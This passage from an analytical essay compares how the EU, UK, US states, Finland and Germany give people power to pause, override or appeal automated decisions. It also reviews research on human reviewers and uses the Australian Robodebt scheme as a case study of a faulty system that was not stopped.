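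### Overriding outputs and stopping systems

The AI Act's main provision on intervention is Article 14, which gives powers to the people who supervise a system and none to the people it affects. Companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these supervisors must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
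- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the tenant's council used a high-risk AI system, its clerk would therefore need a way to depart from the result. Nothing in Article 14 would oblige him to use it for her, or to listen to her first. (The Act might not apply to the council's software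 at all, since systems that only follow rules written by people generally fall outside its definition of AI.)

For a few systems, the Act comes closer to requiring human agreement for every decision. If a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control when they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do a great deal of harm.

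Most of this is not yet in force. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main obligations for systems like these to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is postponed too. The Commission originally proposed postponing three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of those three sections. An employer could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until that rule takes effect. A job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. Until a court rules, people would be wise to ask for an explanation under the GDPR as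 well.

Regulators have their own powers to stop systems. Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority can restrict or ban an organisation's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority did this in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. Under the AI Act, national authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall systems that break the rules. These powers could protect thousands of people at once, but they don't settle anyone's individual claim.

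The affected person has a smaller power to pause. If she disputes the accuracy of her data, Article 18 of the GDPR lets her require the organisation to restrict its use of that data while it checks. That could keep a false record out of the next decision, but it doesn't suspend one the organisation has already made.

The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Another principle calls for information that lets people who are adversely affected challenge a system's output. Governments that adopt the principles make a political commitment, but nobody can sue over it. The principles don't specify who should hold the power to override, so a government could satisfy that part with a good emergency procedure and no individual appeals.

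### Trading one power for another

California's privacy regulations let a business choose which power to provide. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as jobs, housing, education and healthcare, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Suppose a large letting company screens applicants with software. It has three main options:

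- It can have a qualified person take part in every decision. The special rules then don't apply, so it need not offer an opt-out or an appeal.
- It can let the software decide alone, and allow applicants to opt out beforehand.
- It can let the software decide alone without an opt-out, provided that applicants can appeal to a qualified person who can change the result.

Each option protects against a different problem. Opting out suits an applicant who doesn't trust the software, but she has to choose before she knows how it will treat her. An appeal lets her wait for the decision and then focus on what went wrong. Having a reviewer in every case also protects people who would never complain, but someone the reviewer treats badly has no right to appeal under these rules. California lets a business satisfy either the override version or the challenge version of the necessity claim, and doesn't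 require both.

California takes a different approach to discipline and dismissal at work. Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output, though it could still dismiss the worker on other grounds.

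The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer may check the output against the data that produced it, rather than against other evidence such as witness interviews or personnel files. Suppose a faulty door sensor records a warehouse worker as absent for three days, and the software recommends dismissing her. A reviewer who compares the recommendation with the sensor's records will find that they match. A call to her supervisor would reveal the mistake, but the employer does not have to make one.

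The worker's own rights are also limited. She receives a notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, with a contact for more information. She can ask for a description of the data about her, but the employer doesn't have to hear an appeal. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but the legislature removed this, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). According to the National Law Review, workers now depend mainly on state officials to enforce the law and can't recover lost wages under it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is little for a large employer. However, the state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation, so an official could pause a dismissal before the worker has lost months of pay.

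The law also excludes gig workers, such as the Uber and Ola drivers. By contrast, the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and if the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, compensate her. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that weakening the GDPR could make these rights harder to use, because workers rely on it for some of their evidence.

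Colorado has the most demanding definition of human review, but some of the weakest guarantees that anyone will get it. Under *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, a person who receives an adverse decision that software materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also know the system's main limitations and not default to its output. These requirements would probably exclude a reviewer who only checked the door sensor's records.

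However, operators must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute doesn't define the phrase, though the state's attorney general must make rules on how the right will work. A lender might argue that reviewing a refused mortgage is reasonable but that reviewing thousands of refused store cards is not. If that argument succeeds, the store-card applicants will get a description of the decision and a chance to correct false data, but nobody will have to reconsider the result. The right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores, so an applicant with an accurate file and a bad score might have no remedy under this law.

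Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time employee. The US Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's earlier AI law, and in April 2026 the court approved an agreed order that also limits enforcement of the law's replacement. According to The Legal 500, the attorney general can't act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Operators that ignore the law in January may therefore never face a penalty for it, although the law remains valid.

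### Automatic decisions with later review

Some countries let public authorities decide cases with no official involved, as the tenant's council did, as long as somebody can correct the result later. Finland and Germany do this only for decisions that leave little to judgement.

Finland's tax authority was automating large numbers of decisions before any general law covered this. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the authority for doing so without a proper legal basis. Finland's constitution makes individual officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and it wasn't clear who was responsible for a decision that no official had made. Parliament responded with rules that took effect in 2023. An authority may now automate a decision only if the case needs no individual assessment or an official has already made that assessment. The software must follow rules that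 people wrote in advance, which excludes models that derive their rules from past cases. The affected person must also be able to request a free review by an official, unless the decision gave her what she asked for.

Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017. Another legal provision has to authorise each use, and the authority must have no discretion or margin of assessment in the decision. If the person affected raises facts that the software would not have processed, the authority must take them into account. The tax system does this through a field on the return where taxpayers can explain anything they think an official should look at. If someone fills it in, an official has to deal with that part of the return.

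Anyone who receives an automated decision in Germany can challenge it by filing an objection or going to court. For many decisions that impose a burden, such as an order to close a business, a challenge also suspends the decision automatically, though tax demands are an exception. A power to pause can preserve what people already have, but it is much less useful to someone asking for something new. It wouldn't help the tenant, because suspending a refusal doesn't pay her rent. She would need a court to order provisional payments.

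These laws match the earlier distinction between correcting a decision and setting it aside out of sympathy. A German official who reviews such an automated decision has no more discretion than the software had, so he can correct a mistake but can't grant an exception.

### How far the law supports necessity

Hardly any of these laws support the claim that an automated decision is legitimate only if a human can override it. The main exceptions are the rules on closing a platform worker's account and on identifying people from biometric data. Germany permits full automation where a decision leaves no room for an official's judgement, and Britain permits it for most decisions with significant effects.

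The challenge version fits the law better. Finland, Germany, Britain and the EU let public authorities automate important decisions but keep a way to contest them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four apply the GDPR and Britain adapted its rules from it. The rules for private decisions vary more. American lenders have long had to give applicants reasons but not a second decision, and Colorado allows the right to review to be limited because of its cost. If Colorado's legislators thought that no important decision could be legitimate without a possible challenge, it would be strange to excuse operators who find challenges too expensive, though the legislators may have settled for what they could pass.

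Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how an organisation made the decision. Nadia can use it to contest her bank's refusal of a loan if the refusal was automated, but not if a loan officer refused her after a proper assessment, even if he made the same mistake. Legislators may expect a human decision-maker to have listened to her already, which fits the earlier suggestion that a real hearing beforehand can replace an appeal. Or they may distrust machines more than they distrust loan officers. If so, the law is evidence of attitudes to automation, and much weaker evidence of what makes decisions legitimate in general.

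This variety counts against the idea that legitimacy requires one particular arrangement, unless many of these countries are running illegitimate systems. It is compatible with the broader claim that someone must be able to intervene at some point, because every law here leaves a person or institution with some power over the system or its results. Legislators could have had reasons other than legitimacy for including these powers, such as reducing errors or reassuring voters. The table below shows who holds each power, excluding the general powers of courts and legislatures.

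| Law | Who may pause | Who may override | Who may revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data-protection authority; the affected person can have disputed data restricted during checks | No general requirement before a decision takes effect | Operator's staff, when the affected person contests the decision |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Data-protection regulator | No general requirement before a decision takes effect | Operator's staff, when the affected person contests the decision |
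| EU AI Act (Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027) | Operator's supervisors; national authorities | Operator's supervisors | The system's maker, on its own initiative or by order; no right for the affected person to a new decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No specific power for the worker | A human being must decide to suspend or close an account | The platform, when the worker asks for a review |
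| California privacy regulations (existing uses from January 2027) | Nobody specifically; the affected person may be able to opt out beforehand | A qualified reviewer, if the business includes one | A qualified reviewer, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Labor Commissioner, by temporary order | A reviewer, who can stop the employer from using the output | No right to an appeal within the company |
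| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No specific power | No requirement before a decision takes effect | A reviewer chosen by the operator, on request, where commercially reasonable |
| Finland | The authority handling the review | An official, where the case needs individual assessment | An official, when the affected person asks for a review |
| Germany | For many burdensome decisions, a challenge suspends the effect automatically | An official, where the person raises facts that the software missed | The authority, after an objection or on its own initiative |

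## Do human review and appeals correct wrong decisions?

The tenant's council could satisfy most of these laws by authorizing a clerk to change the software's decisions. That would help tenants only if he changed the decisions that were wrong. He might let a wrong refusal stand because the software produced it, or replace a correct one because he misread a payslip.

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human review works well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that any of these measures protect people. Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably provide any of these forms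 of oversight. The evidence, including some published since, suggests that some reviewers are much less reliable than others.

### Following the system, and whom it is about

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The clerk would make a commission error if he confirmed the tenant's refusal with her payslips open on his desk. According to research that Green cites, police officers in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

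People can also trust a system too little, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where people could in principle find the answer. Most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested, where every forecaster will sometimes be wrong. If this pattern holds, a clerk checking someone's past income is more likely to agree too readily with the system, and a judge looking at a risk score is more likely to ignore it.

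Reviewers may also show selective adherence, which means following a system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

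In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The result was the same in the second experiment, with 904 people, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this selective adherence. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials unusually alert to discrimination.

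The first result shows that people didn't give an algorithm special deference, but they might have deferred too much to both advisers. The second result suggests that a council shouldn't judge its clerk only by how many mistakes he corrects, because he could correct many mistakes, but mainly for the tenants he finds believable.

### Reviewers who know nothing extra

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how letting people change a prediction affects its accuracy. They asked 292 people, about half of them students at one Swiss university, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short pupil profiles, with facts such as favourite subject and family background, and earned more for accurate predictions. Participants could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally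 accurate on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that had to submit the advice unchanged and 184 to one that could adjust it.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its advice, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. But the power to adjust also made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustment and 18.0 with it, a statistically significant difference. Participants who could make adjustments were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

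These participants changed the advice 63% of the time, so they were not simply accepting it. But they adjusted badly wrong predictions, those off by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than predictions with smaller errors (60% compared with 64%). When they did adjust a badly wrong prediction, they also moved it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

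It is hard to see how participants could have done so, since they had the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether their earlier adjustments had helped. If a pupil with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, nothing in the profile would have revealed it. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts, or people with other information, might perform differently. Their experiment is therefore a good model of a loan officer who sees only Nadia's score and the data behind it, but a poor model of one who has also seen her new employment contract.

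### Overrides in bail hearings

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. One common tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges can disregard. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time. By contrast, participants in a laboratory experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Neither figure measures whether people were right to follow or ignore the advice.

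Green thinks that judges usually override these tools for the worse. Studies from several parts of the United States found that judges often detained people whom the tools recommended releasing. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study that found a racial gap widened because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. The power to override therefore let judges add bias to any already in the score.

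An override is not necessarily a mistake, because a judge may have legitimate aims that the score leaves out, but it would be difficult to justify the racial differences that way. Judges can also correct errors in only one direction. Researchers in Maryland studied sentencing recommendations that contained errors by the people who prepared them. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

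Some judges do better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* describes how researchers tried to find out why by collecting facts from case reports, including homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a statistical model made it better at predicting the decisions of the more successful judges and worse at predicting those of the less successful ones. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave before trial.

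Both groups could depart from the recommendation and had other facts to consider, but they used different facts. A court could therefore improve its overrides by finding out which reasons tend to go with good overrides and telling its judges, though a judge might reasonably object to having colleagues' results turned into a new formula.

### When staff noticed a faulty score

The best-known evidence that staff can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If any child in a report scores at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

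The county later discovered that some database searches had returned zeros instead of real information, so the tool had shown workers some incorrect scores. Most of the scores shown were correct or close to it, but some were on the wrong side of the threshold for a mandatory investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They also found that introducing the tool had not significantly reduced or worsened existing racial and socio-economic disparities.

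The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history would have looked odd. The result carries more weight than an experiment with students because it comes from a real workplace where decisions had consequences. However, it shows only that workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and they may have missed some errors. Recalculating scores later is also imperfect, because some information about a family changes as its case develops.

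*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection that used outside data on children's health to judge the results. It found that an algorithm can improve decisions even when workers don't follow its predictions by rote. The rate at which workers agree with an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of whether the two work well together. An operator might lose some of the benefit if it punished workers for every departure from the predictions, or if it set a quota of overrides to prove that they were thinking for themselves.

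### Do explanations help reviewers?

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers tell which outputs are wrong. In an online hiring exercise, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job, using each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were set 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how much each qualification had raised or lowered the score.

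Participants could spot some errors by comparing the charts with the applicants' CVs. For example, one chart showed that an applicant's final grade had counted heavily against her, although her CV showed an above-average grade. But participants who had the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better, just as participants in the FCA's experiment on credit decisions felt more confident when they had more information.

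Participants noticed some of the errors. On a 100-point scale, their ratings were on average about 27 points away from the inaccurate scores and about 15 points away from the accurate ones. However, applicants with inaccurate scores still received lower ratings, and moving away from an accurate score would usually have made a rating worse. The finding about explanations comes from an exploratory analysis of a single type of chart. Only about 40% of participants had ever recruited anyone, although experience didn't seem to change the results. Hunsicker and colleagues note that explanations have helped people detect errors in some other studies.

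Green reviews similar results and concludes that explanations and transparency often make reviewers worse at spotting mistakes. Experienced professionals may just find explanations irrelevant. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), American judges saw counterfactual explanations of PSA scores. They at first mistook the altered details for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the details were hypothetical, they ignored them because they had to decide about the actual defendant.

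Having reviewers form their own view before they see the software's answer seems more promising. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. So the council might have its clerk work out a claim from the payslips before looking at the software's answer. This would take longer, and a council that automated its claims to save time may be reluctant to do each one twice.

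### Who appeals, and who wins

An appeal has one clear advantage over a review by staff, because the person who brings it often has information the system lacks. The tenant knows that the £180 was a tax refund. But she has to realise that the refusal is wrong and find time to dispute it, probably while worrying about the rent. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts this burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

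In the United States, few people appeal when a Medicare Advantage plan refuses to pay for treatment. Private insurers run these plans for older and disabled people, and often require approval in advance. According to KFF, a health-policy research organisation, insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

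People appealed 11.7% of denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those, or about 9.6% of all denials. The reversal rate for appeals can't be applied to all denials, because people choose which ones to appeal and are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Nobody reviewed the 88.3% that went unappealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 97.9%, if they were all wrong.

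Even the lower figure may be too high, because a doctor sometimes wins an appeal by sending a document missing from the first request. The figures also combine automated decisions with human ones, so they can't show how well the insurers' software performs. And they include no mistaken approvals, because patients don't appeal when an insurer agrees to pay for treatment they don't need.

Platform moderation in Europe has the same problem on a larger scale. Under the Digital Services Act, a user who fails to persuade a platform to restore a post can take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in roughly half of the cases they closed. The users who take a dispute this far are unusually persistent, so neither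 the overturn rate nor the small number of disputes shows how many of the billions of restrictions in the Act's public database were mistakes.

### Ten thousand decisions

An invented example shows how little the reversal rate has to do with the number of mistakes. Suppose a council's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. People appeal against 10% of the wrong decisions, which is 50, and a panel corrects 60% of those, which is 30. That leaves 470 wrong decisions. Some people will also appeal against correct decisions. If the panel always rejects those appeals, the results are:

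| Appeals against correct decisions | Total appeals | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong decisions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 470 |
| 250 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 470 |
| 950 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 470 |

The software is equally accurate in each row, and the panel corrects the same 30 mistakes. A council could cite a reversal rate of 3% to look good, while its critics could cite 50%. To find the real error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody complained about.

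Having staff review every decision could add more mistakes than it removes, as with the clerks' review of benefit claims described earlier. If staff correct 40% of the 500 wrong decisions (200) but wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 correct ones (285), the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 585.

In general, let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, f the share of wrong decisions that reviewers fix, and h the share of correct decisions that they spoil. Reviewing everything reduces the number of errors only if:

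f × e > h × (1 − e), or h < f × e / (1 − e)

If the software gets 5% of decisions wrong and reviewers correct 40% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.4%. Reviewing every decision therefore becomes harder to justify as the software improves, unless the reviewers improve too.

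This counts every error equally, which may be unreasonable. If the 200 corrections saved people from eviction and the 285 new mistakes were small overpayments, many people would prefer the 585 errors. A total doesn't show how much harm each mistake did or whom it affected, so the council would need to record both.

### What a reviewer needs

A right to review can fail because staff, although they see many cases, often have no information that the system lacks. It can also fail because few people appeal, even though those who do have new information. The studies suggest what the council would have to provide to avoid these failures.

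Human review can correct a wrong decision only if someone involved has the final authority to replace it. The reviewer can still need someone else's approval. Workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor to approve the change. But the dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act can't bind a platform, so a user may win her case and still not get her post back.

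A reviewer also needs information that could show the system is wrong. The tenant's payslips provide it, as did the telephone calls in Allegheny County, but the profiles in Sele and Chugunova's experiment did not. Such information isn't always enough. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of advisers at a college that uses an algorithm, cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when they weren't.

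Using that information takes time. A clerk who must review 200 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each. He could confirm that the letter contains a figure above £1,420, but he could hardly ask the tenant where the £180 came from. *Discretion in the Loop* also cites a finding that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report a similar effect for complex tasks.

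A competent clerk needs to know the benefit rules, and it would help to know which mistakes the software tends to make. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green points out the more basic problem that organisations often adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This problem is most serious when the output is a prediction, such as a score for rent arrears, because no rule can confirm it. People who review predictions at least need to learn how their past overrides turned out, or they can't tell whether they are making things worse.

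A competent reviewer may still lack independence. One judge interviewed for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* had been asked to defer to the PSA, although its developer and the courts say judges don't have to follow it. Several judges who said they focused on the details of the case also said they often deferred to the score. People tend to underestimate how much an algorithm influences them, so a manager can't establish that reviewers are independent by asking them. Making reviewers answerable to someone for their reasons may help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues report that social accountability reduces automation bias.

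But holding reviewers to account can also shield the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology hadn't failed. The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. According to Green, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief, not they, could decide whether the department used a system like that.

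Green therefore wants the main check to happen before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case. If officials trust a system only because staff will override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. This is sensible advice about bad systems, but it doesn't replace appeals, because no one can foresee every unusual claim in advance.

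Appeals can reveal which parts of a system need repair. Suppose that 300 of the council's 500 wrong decisions involve tax refunds, and that 18 of the panel's 30 corrections do too. If the panel only decides individual cases, 470 mistakes remain. But suppose the panel records its reasons, and someone with the authority to correct the software and reopen every claim involving a tax refund notices the pattern. The council can then fix the other 282 tax refund mistakes, mostly for people who would never have appealed, leaving 188 wrong decisions.

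## What happened when faulty systems were not stopped?

In 2016 and 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled that the government's method of calculating certain welfare debts couldn't by itself prove that anyone owed the money. The department reconsidered the debts of the people who had appealed but kept using the method against everyone else until November 2019.

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) is the fullest account of the scheme, which became known as Robodebt. It followed a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The Dutch childcare benefits affair lasted even longer, while the British government withdrew an unpopular grading formula after four days. Somebody had the power to stop the system in each case, so the main question is why some of them used that power and others didn't.

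### How averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that it reaches people when they are short of money. Before Robodebt, if a recipient's reported earnings didn't match what her employers had told the tax office, a compliance officer could contact her and ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. Under Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services wrote to the recipient and told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or agreed with her employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the averaged income would have ruled out any benefit she had received, the software treated that benefit as a debt.

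Suppose Leah earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
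| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. Leah had reported all her income correctly and owed nothing, but the scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her alleged debt to A$6,435.

Replying might not have prevented Leah's debt. The website would have shown her employer's name and her yearly income, both correct, and if she had confirmed them the software would have averaged her income anyway. To disprove the debt she might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and officials had left their division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By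 late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Five years of warnings

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers raised the same concern. Human Services also had evidence from a 2014 analysis, which showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to an official summary of the Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

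In February 2015 the minister was told in a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and indicated that no new legislation was needed.

More warnings followed. About 60% of people in a 2015 pilot never responded, so the software would probably have to average most people's incomes. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department the following January. By then newspapers were running many stories about false debts. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, a Senate committee recommended putting the online programme on hold and reassessing every debt based on averaging.

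The department did pause the system, at least partly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) dates the pause to January 2017. The official summary describes a narrower suspension of averaging from February to August, for people who had received a letter but hadn't completed the process. A pause gives people a chance to find out what is wrong, but in either case officials used the time to address the complaints that were simplest to fix. They made the system easier to use and kept the averaging.

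The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have exposed the underlying fault. His April 2017 report described how the software filled gaps in people's records with averaged figures, but concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Social Services had at first sent him a new legal opinion that supported averaging and withheld the 2014 advice that didn't. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem.

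The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because the key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made the scheme harder to stop. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement and that those in power can exploit. No one has shown that the Ombudsman acted in bad faith, but the departments still benefited from his investigation in that way.

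### Correcting one debt to protect the rest

The tribunal could set a debt aside, but its first-level decisions were unpublished, so one person's win couldn't easily help anyone else. If Human Services thought the tribunal was wrong, it should have referred the decisions to Social Services to consider an appeal, which might have produced a more authoritative ruling. Instead, it followed the tribunal's order in each case but ignored its reasoning when handling other people's debts.

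In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and the department recalculated it five days after she filed. The following month, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish that she owed anything. The department could have defended the method before a judge, but it used its power to revise her debt and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case and avoid a ruling that would have affected hundreds of thousands of other decisions.

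A second claimant, Deanna Amato, filed her case that June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer, advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. On 19 November the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Soon afterwards the Federal Court declared, as part of the settlement with Amato, that averaging was not enough to establish a debt.

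Robodebt is awkward for the challenge version of the necessity claim because it formally met that version's requirement by giving people a right of appeal. The Royal Commission concluded that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this kind. Appeals protected some of the people who made them, but the scheme could survive only because most people did not appeal.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.77 billion, but saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million. Some of the harm could not be repaired. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts.

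### When the judges agreed with the rule

Robodebt broke the law. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials and judges believed for years that the law required them to be harsh.

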